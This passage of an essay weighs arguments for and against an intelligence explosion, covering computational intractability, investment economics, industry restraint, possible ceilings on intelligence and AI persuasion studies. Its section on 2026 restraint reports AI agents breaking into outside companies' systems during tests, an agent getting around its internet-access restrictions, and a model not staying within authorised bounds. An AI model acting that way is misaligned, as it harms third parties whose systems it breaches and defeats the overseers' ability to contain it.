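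Computer scientists call a problem intractable if, for any algorithm that solves every case, the worst-case running time grows impractically fast as the cases get bigger. A problem can therefore be intractable even if most of the cases people meet in practice are easy.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh used the limits of computation to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He pointed out that even exponential improvement in computers is too slow for problems whose required computation grows faster than exponentially. No improvement will help with undecidable problems, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. Walsh expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, so he doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow, not that engineers could build a mind.

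Walsh also conceded that AI often relies on heuristics, shortcuts that usually give good answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. For example, finding the best set of items to load into the van is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but fast methods can guarantee a set worth at least 99 per cent as much. Walsh added, correctly, that heuristics have limits too. As far as anyone knows, no fast method for finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another can guarantee even a rough approximation in every case.

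These limits apply to people as well as machines, unless the brain does something no computer can do, as Penrose believes. People who load vans don't check every set of items, and engineers design chips and aircraft without finding the best possible design. A machine that used better shortcuts could outdo them without solving any intractable problem.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

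The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to building a mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) restates their argument in detail before criticising it.

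Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. Using these, she has to find a program A, no longer than a set length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the size of its description, A(s) is the behaviour the program chooses, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. For example, if 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time.

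The program only has to do better than guessing by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and her colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their theorem is that it is intractable. They infer that real engineers, who work in worse conditions, face a task at least as hard.

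The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, she could apply it to these examples and see whether the resulting program beat chance. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such method can exist.

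Michael Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and her colleagues introduce the problem with examples taken from records of human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. Such sources include cryptographic functions, whose outputs are designed to look random, and a method that works on human behaviour may well fail on those. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could imitate, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more orderly than the output of cryptographic functions, since people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

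Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. The mathematics uses nothing specific to human behaviour, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that learning to label the photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling bright images from dark ones.

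Van Rooij and her colleagues might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the examples in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and often use pen and paper for such tasks. Examples that included the written steps might be much easier to learn from. If the examples left out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but we would learn little from that about how hard it is to build a mind.

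Guerzhoy's criticism succeeds, though he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is possible. To repair the proof, someone would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. They would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that learned to classify ImageNet's images well, for example, had a design that suited natural images.

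Children learn to behave like humans from a limited number of examples, so a physical system with the right biases can do it. But children inherit biases that evolved over a very long time, and engineers have to find their own. How hard that is depends on what the biases are, and no general theorem about learning can settle it.

### Early success and the first-step fallacy

If we can't show in advance that complexity rules out building a mind, the case that engineers can build one depends partly on their progress so far. But in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers for treating each early success as a first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon, since climbing brings the monkey closer but can never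 get it there.

Dreyfus had good grounds for the charge when he began making it in the 1960s. Programs that did well on puzzles or in small artificial worlds usually failed outside them, and engineers had to write new rules for each new task. Since 2012, however, engineers have applied the same basic approach, training large neural networks on large amounts of data, to images, speech, translation, conversation and programming. When one method works on so many tasks, its successes are less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one task.

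That doesn't prove that the method leads all the way to a human-level mind. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) discusses critics who accept that AI has made good progress but see no clear route from current systems to AGI. It replies that the leading systems do not yet seem to have reached a limit, given enough computing power. But a method that can't lead to AGI could also keep improving until it reached its limit.

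Landgrebe and Smith question whether the progress is as large as it appears. They argue that prominent tests of AI are unreliable because the questions have leaked into the training data, the tests are badly constructed, or developers have aimed for high scores. In such cases, rising scores are poor evidence of rising ability, which is a reason to judge systems by work that nobody could have prepared them for, such as finding a fault in newly written software.

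The objection is easier to assess when critics name an ability they think current methods will never produce. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Erik Larson, who argues that AGI requires abductive inference, or reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it, and that current ideas in computer science offer no way to achieve this. Language models now do at least a modest amount of abductive inference when they work out why a program has failed. They may not do it as well or as generally as people, but their makers didn't need a theory of abduction to get them that far.

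## What economic incentive can and cannot guarantee

Even if engineers could build a human-level mind, somebody would have to decide to build it and find the money. Chalmers assumes that people who are able to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. A large reward supplies the motivation, so it can lead people to build what they are able to build.

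A reward can pay for more attempts at a problem, but it can't guarantee success, because the number of attempts needed depends on the problem. Harris counted a cure for Alzheimer's disease among the reasons people will keep improving their machines. Anyone who found that cure would become very rich, yet drug companies searched for decades without finding it. Similarly, if a better machine takes ten times as much research as the last one, offering more money for it won't reduce the research needed.

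Someone replying to Muehlhauser online asks whether Democritus could also have predicted travel between galaxies. Such travel is physically possible, but Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 25 million years to get there, and the people who paid for it would get nothing back. An intelligence explosion might likewise be possible but never worth its cost.

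This shows that an explosion doesn't follow from physicalism alone. But it doesn't help us much in judging how likely one is, because AI companies can sell each model they make along the way, whereas a ship to Andromeda earns nothing until it arrives.

### The investment condition

Private investors will keep funding better machines only while they expect each generation to return more than it costs. Suppose the first generation costs 1 unit and brings in 10, and with each later generation the cost triples and the revenue doubles.

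| Generations after the first | Cost | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 9 | 40 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 | 80 | 53 |
| 4 | 81 | 160 | 79 |
| 5 | 243 | 320 | 77 |
| 6 | 729 | 640 | −89 |

Investment stops at the sixth generation, even if engineers know how to build it. Profits rise until the fourth, so anyone who looked only at profits would have little warning.

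A higher initial return would delay the end of investment but not prevent it. If the first generation brought in 1,000 times its cost, investment would stop at the eighteenth generation after it instead of the sixth. In the long run, it matters more whether revenue grows as fast as cost. If revenue also tripled each time, investors would never have to stop for lack of profit. The real growth rates are unknown, and costs might rise more slowly if machines took over the research. Six generations might also be enough to reach superintelligence before investment stopped.

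People do abandon technologies that work. Concorde began carrying passengers faster than sound in 1976, and the airlines retired it in 2003 because it was no longer profitable.

Governments sometimes pay for projects that make no profit, as the United States did with the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. They could keep funding AI after private investors gave up, but not indefinitely. If a generation of AI cost $725 billion, roughly what four large technology companies plan to invest in 2026, and the cost tripled with each new generation, the fifth generation after it would cost about $176 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

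### How strong the incentive is

The four companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put their capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and reported the $725 billion plan after their first-quarter results. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) both gave a range of $720–740 billion at the end of October. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

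Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion. According to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, Microsoft spent less than expected in the third quarter because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, not because it had changed its plans. Its incentive was as strong as before, but it couldn't spend on capacity that wasn't ready.

Capital spending shows what companies expect to earn. The best evidence of what they do earn comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has had to disclose its accounts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in order to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025 (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). The company also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the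 first nine months of 2026, but most of that came from changes in the accounting value of its convertible notes and similar liabilities, so it is weak evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. These figures imply that its operating costs rose by about 66 per cent while its revenue rose by 47 per cent. Costs grew faster than revenue, as in the worked example. But a change over one quarter doesn't establish a trend, and some of the costs were presumably for models that Anthropic had not yet begun to sell.

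The evidence on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is weaker. Axios relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Annual recurring revenue is also a projection from current sales, so it isn't comparable with the money Anthropic reported taking in.

Companies that rent out computing power are earning more too. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103 per cent in a year and Amazon's cloud revenue by 39 per cent, though not all of this comes from AI.

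The economic incentive to develop AI increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders, and it can weaken long before the technology reaches any limit if they come to expect lower returns. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash. Lenders would cover that gap only if they believed in the returns. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in AI shares as investors began to doubt that data centres and chips would pay off quickly. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

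### Why automating AI research pays

AI companies have a further reason to invest, since they can use their own products to make the next ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that companies automate. Most of it happens on computers, there are often clear measures of success, and the companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Automating it would also give a company a major advantage over its rivals.

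The possible gain is very large. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one such company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Some of the paper's co-authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so they have inside knowledge of the business, but their employers also benefit when people believe the gain is this large.

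AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so these companies don't have to wait for full automation to benefit. Automated research could also make the investment condition easier to meet by making each new generation cheaper to develop. Whether those savings would last depends on how quickly the research gets harder, which companies can't control by spending more.

### Reasons to hold back

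Chalmers divides the defeaters in his argument into situational ones, such as a disaster, and motivational ones, where people could create more intelligent systems but lack sufficient motivation. Economic incentive can overcome the motivational kind, but only if it outweighs whatever people fear.

An economic incentive works only if it motivates whoever is making the decision. Chalmers allows that we or our successors might choose to prevent a singularity. Once machines design machines, an intelligent system might not care about profit, and it might decline to build a replacement that didn't share its aims.

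The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that without a classification of defeaters, Chalmers's argument amounts only to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. Chalmers's division of defeaters answers part of this complaint, but it is unclear whether cost counts as one. If it does, and superintelligence would cost more than anyone was willing to pay, his argument survives but no intelligence explosion occurs.

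In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz raised a similar objection with a different defeater. He took Chalmers to be arguing that the singularity was inevitable, and said that the argument "proves both too much and too little". As Chalmers summarises the objection, if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and we are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would be likely to destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations without watching them, and could protect themselves against any danger from inside.

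Prinz also suggested that we might destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers agreed that we might, but was content to conclude that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That argument can be sound even if defeaters are very likely, so it can't show that the singularity is inevitable. That would require a separate argument that no defeater will occur.

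### The restraint of 2026

Several AI companies paused some training in 2026 despite the financial incentive to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

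OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within what testers authorised it to do.

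These decisions show that companies don't always use an ability as soon as they have it, even when the reward would be very large. They are weaker evidence that companies would give up profit for safety, because the safer choice was also partly in their financial interest. Customers are unlikely to trust an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, and an accident could bring lawsuits or new laws. A harder test would be a model that was safe enough to sell but dangerous to use for designing its successors.

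Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to set a pace. Both companies promised to admit evaluators, which is the only one of the three measures that a company can adopt alone. Evaluators may detect dangers, but admitting them doesn't slow development.

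Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in February 2026 in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The US government has refused to impose a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in late September in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The president and the heads of six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

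### Whether competition makes restraint temporary

Anthropic's policy change illustrates the usual reason to expect restraint to fail. A company may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, because its rivals would take its customers and the technology would arrive anyway. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, applies the same reasoning to every large company and government. It argues that once generally intelligent machines are feasible, each will be "forced to build and use them" or risk extinction.

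In the worked example, competition leads a company to build two more generations of its model. Without rivals, a company that can keep selling its existing model for the same revenue will pay for a new generation only if the extra revenue exceeds the cost. The third generation after the first would add 40 units of revenue at a cost of 27, but the fourth would add 80 at a cost of 81, so the company would stop after the third. A company that expects to lose all its customers unless it releases a new model will compare that model's whole revenue with its cost, and so will continue to the fifth. It won't build a sixth, and if rivals also force prices down, even the fifth may not be profitable.

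Spending commitments add to the pressure. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The commitments will presumably fall due over many years, but they make it hard for the company to afford selling less than it planned. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic, in the same filing that set out its growth, warned that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety work.

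High costs can also make restraint easier to organise. The essay from the Future of Life Institute assumes that intelligent machines will be relatively cheap. If each generation instead takes hundreds of billions of dollars and enormous data centres, only a few companies and countries can compete, and they will find it hard to hide their work. Chan and colleagues propose limits on how fast AI capabilities may rise, closer oversight of data centres, and tools for checking whether countries keep their agreements. Each of these could make a company or country less afraid that its rivals were cheating, though none would remove the temptation to race.

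Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries for a singularity to occur, so a pause of a few weeks has almost no bearing on it. To prevent a singularity for centuries, everyone able to bring one about would have to hold back through many changes of government, perhaps while costs fell. That seems unlikely without strong enforcement. But a lasting ban is still possible, and anyone who claims that a singularity is certain has to rule it out.

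Some writers treat competition as the reason to be certain that the singularity will come. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge claimed that people could be more confident that the singularity would come than about how it would come. Ten years later he gave the desire for competitive advantage as a further reason, arguing that people would stop at nothing to be first.

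Fisher and Severini find a similar pattern in later books. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, appeals to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Fisher and Severini think that at other times he writes as if technology had its own momentum. Each writer starts with a past trend and adds a reason why it can't stop, and the claim of inevitability depends on that reason.

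Fisher and Severini say that a confident prediction of human-level AI requires, among other things, the belief that technology will keep progressing exponentially. An argument from incentives requires only that each step be worth its cost to someone who can pay, which people can check one generation at a time.

Fisher and Severini's more important point is that believing human-level AI is inevitable can help make it so. Companies and governments that think somebody will certainly build the technology have a reason to build it first, and their spending convinces others that they must do the same. If human-level AI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini conclude, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People who come to doubt that the race is unavoidable may be more willing to slow it. Like money, though, belief can persuade companies to attempt the next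 machine without making it any easier to design.

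## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

Suppose somebody pays for a human-level machine and engineers build it. An intelligence explosion also needs machines above the human level, and Chalmers argues for these separately. Computer products go out of date soon after they appear because engineers keep improving them, and he expects the same to happen with AI. His argument for the extension premise runs as follows:

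- If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
- If an extendible method produced it, we will soon be able to extend that method.
- Extending the method will yield AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The last two premises are therefore true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible.

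### Which methods engineers can extend

Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. As Chalmers remarks, better sex doesn't produce babies who are geniuses.

Brain emulation has a similar problem. Making an emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain, so a perfect copy of an average brain has average intelligence. Emulations might still help to produce AI+. They could do research while running on fast hardware or working in large groups, researchers could try altering them, and studying them could teach us how thinking works. But some other method would have to take machines past the human level.

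Machine learning looks much more extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. Chalmers thinks if AI is possible, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. The leading AI systems now come from machine learning, so his premise that AI will come from an extendible method is more plausible than it was in 2010, when nobody knew which method would succeed.

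Walsh disputes the claim that we will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. He wrote in 2016 that progress in these algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that an algorithm often reaches a level of performance on a task that no amount of adjustment can improve. He also pointed out that a system doesn't get better at designing learning algorithms by getting better at recognising speech. People, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to learn how to learn.

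Walsh's comparison with speech recognition counts against the idea that machines will improve themselves, but the extension premise also allows for improvements made by people. He also said the recent gains had come largely from bigger networks and more data, which supports Chalmers because making networks bigger is one way of extending the method.

The pace of improvement has since become easier to measure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, say that the computation needed to match the best ImageNet network of 2012 has fallen by a factor of about three a year. Over ten years, that would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000. Needing less computation to reach an old standard doesn't show that systems can reach a higher one, though. Genewein and colleagues also report that when today's models compute for longer on a problem, their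 performance improves only up to a point, then levels off fairly quickly.

### Two reasons the ceiling might be at our level

An opponent can accept that machines will reach the human level and still deny that they will pass it. Perhaps no mind could be much more intelligent than ours, or perhaps such minds are possible but people can't create them. Chalmers thinks neither claim is very plausible, though he admits he can't rule them out.

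It would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence. People differ in intelligence, so the average human is not at the limit, although the most intelligent human might be. The human brain also has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, but engineers can ignore both constraints.

A subtler version is that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change to a mind like ours would make it worse. Gradual improvement would then stop there, even if better minds were possible. Chalmers replies that minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, so it is unlikely that every small change would be for the worse. Designers can also go straight to a very different design, as engineers did when they replaced the propeller engine with the jet.

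A limit on the minds we can build at just our own level would also seem a coincidence, unless something tied the limit to us. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible reason, the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from what people have produced, so they learn concepts people already have. Genewein and colleagues consider a model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, would arrive at general relativity. If models can only recombine human concepts, a single model might never surpass us except in speed and memory.

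This is a better reason to expect a ceiling than either coincidence, but the thought experiment sets a very hard test. No one living before Newton could have worked out general relativity either. It took many scientists more than two centuries, and they had experiments and observations to learn from. A model that failed the test could still be more intelligent than any human.

Models don't have to learn only from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero program became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of a game determine who won, so the program could learn which moves worked without human examples. But someone who proposes a new scientific concept usually has to test it against the physical world, which is slower.

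Even if no single model could surpass us, a large group of them might. Copies of a model can share everything they learn, and a company can start more of them whenever it has the computing power. Genewein and colleagues count such a group as one system, and they call it superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least once groups are included. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a critic who follows him could accept this and still say that no individual machine had passed the ceiling.

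### What physics allows

Physics limits every thinking machine. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 K, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

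Other limits are much further away. Hans Bremermann calculated from relativity and quantum mechanics that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reached a similar figure of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. That computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and use it for computing, and nobody knows how to build one.

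How close the brain is to Landauer's limit depends on how much it computes, and the published estimates differ enormously. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated how much a computer would need to simulate the brain at various levels of detail.

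| Quantity | Amount per second |
|---|---|
| Probably enough to match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ operations |
| Simulating the firing of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ operations |
| Most that 20 watts could pay for at 310 K (Landauer) | 7 × 10²¹ erasures |
| Simulating neurons' electrical behaviour in detail (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² operations |
| Simulating their chemistry as well (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ operations |

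The last two estimates exceed Landauer's limit for a brain. This is consistent with physics because they measure the computation a digital computer would need to simulate the brain, and simulating a system can take far more computation than the system itself performs.

At Landauer's limit, the brain's energy is enough to erase 7 million bits for each operation Carlsmith thinks is needed. But an operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the brain's energy is enough for only 7,000 times as many operations as Carlsmith thinks are needed. If we also replace his estimate with the 10¹⁸ operations for simulating the firing of neurons, the energy is enough for only about seven times as many as needed. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased very little could in principle do more operations with the same energy.

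This uncertainty matters less for machines, because they aren't limited to the brain's 20 watts. A gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power as a brain. So even if the brain were close to the most efficient computer that physics allows, machines could still do far more computing than we do.

We can't infer that machines that think faster than people would be far more intelligent. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Genewein and colleagues add that we can rarely tell from the known limits whether a superintelligent machine could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Under the laws of physics, machine intelligence must stop increasing somewhere, but nothing in physics suggests that it must stop near the human level. We also can't tell from physics how quickly machines would reach the limit.

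### Growth that levels off

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis argued that growth in nature is never exponential for long. Apparently exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. A population of rabbits on an island follows this curve, and its growth slows as food runs short.

Genewein and colleagues also expect rapid growth in AI to turn into an S-curve eventually, but they say nobody knows when that would happen once AI does AI research. The ceiling is very hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. Two abilities could both start at 1 and roughly double every year at first, even though one will level off at 100 and the other at 10,000.

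| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |

If the human level were 7, both abilities would pass it within three years, and even a small measurement error would prevent us from determining which had the higher ceiling.

Modis's argument works against predictions of infinite growth or of an exponential trend that continues indefinitely. It doesn't work against Good, because a steep S-curve that flattened far above the human level would still be an intelligence explosion. To use S-curves against Good, a critic needs a separate reason to think the ceiling is near the human level.

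### Limits set by the task

Walsh objects to treating the human level as a special point. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to humans, and people differ too, so he asks whether runaway growth would start when machines pass the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we had thought, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about our intelligence.

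Walsh uses this argument against the idea that passing the human level will set off an explosion, but it works equally well against a ceiling there. He accepts that we have no reason to think we are close to a limit, but adds that we have little reason to think the limit is far above us. Intelligence might have limits that emerge from its complexity. He thinks human social groups have such limits, since people can keep up only about 100 to 250 stable relationships.

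A ceiling is easier to locate for a particular task than for intelligence in general. An adult who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can always force at least a draw, so no machine can beat her. Chess left much more room for improvement over human play, and programs now beat every human player, though none has been proven to play perfectly. Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level depends on how many important tasks are like chess in this respect.

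In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many real tasks involve a lot of irreducible uncertainty, and that skilled people already perform them about as well as anyone could. For example, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the web forum LessWrong, a critic said that events had falsified these predictions or soon would.

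Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who can use AI themselves. By this standard, the human level rises as better tools let people do more. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing machines with people who have only the technology of 2010. The choice of comparison matters little to Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion could also happen if people working with AI designed better AI, which then helped them design still better AI, though the people might slow it down.

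### Forecasting

Forecasting might leave little room for improvement. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent and scores 0.24 on average, which is the best possible average. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.25 on average, so a superintelligent machine could improve on that by at most 0.01.

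But how much uncertainty is irreducible depends on how much information the forecaster has. A machine with data from every local poll might correctly put the candidate's chance at 90 per cent, and its average score would then be 0.09. Weather forecasts similarly improved as meteorologists got more measurements and faster computers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show that people already use nearly all the information that could help.

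Forecasting contests provide some evidence. In the Metaculus Cup, entrants estimate the probabilities of future events. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, according to the Guardian's *British AI startup beats humans in international forecasting competition* (2025). By then, AI could compete with good forecasters, but several people still beat it. The result doesn't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor were right, because it is more than a year old and their prediction was about trained teams.

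### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the policies, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

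In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. They did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates for individual persuaders in these experiments was above the AI's average.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Under those limits it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, whether or not that information is accurate.

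In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

Skilled people were clearly not at the ceiling for persuasion by text. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving away a few pence is only a mild case of that, if it is one at all. Much of the persuasion also wore off. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and in the charity experiment, its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that outperforms people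 by writing faster isn't more intelligent by Chalmers's definition, but it does show that a machine can far exceed people at a task without reasoning better than they do.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the only problem that had defeated every AI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't explain such a large rise.

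With a score like this, the machine has passed the human level in one respect, since few if any individuals could solve problems from so many branches of mathematics. That doesn't make it a better mathematician than the people who wrote the problems, because they had to think of worthwhile questions and it only had to answer them.

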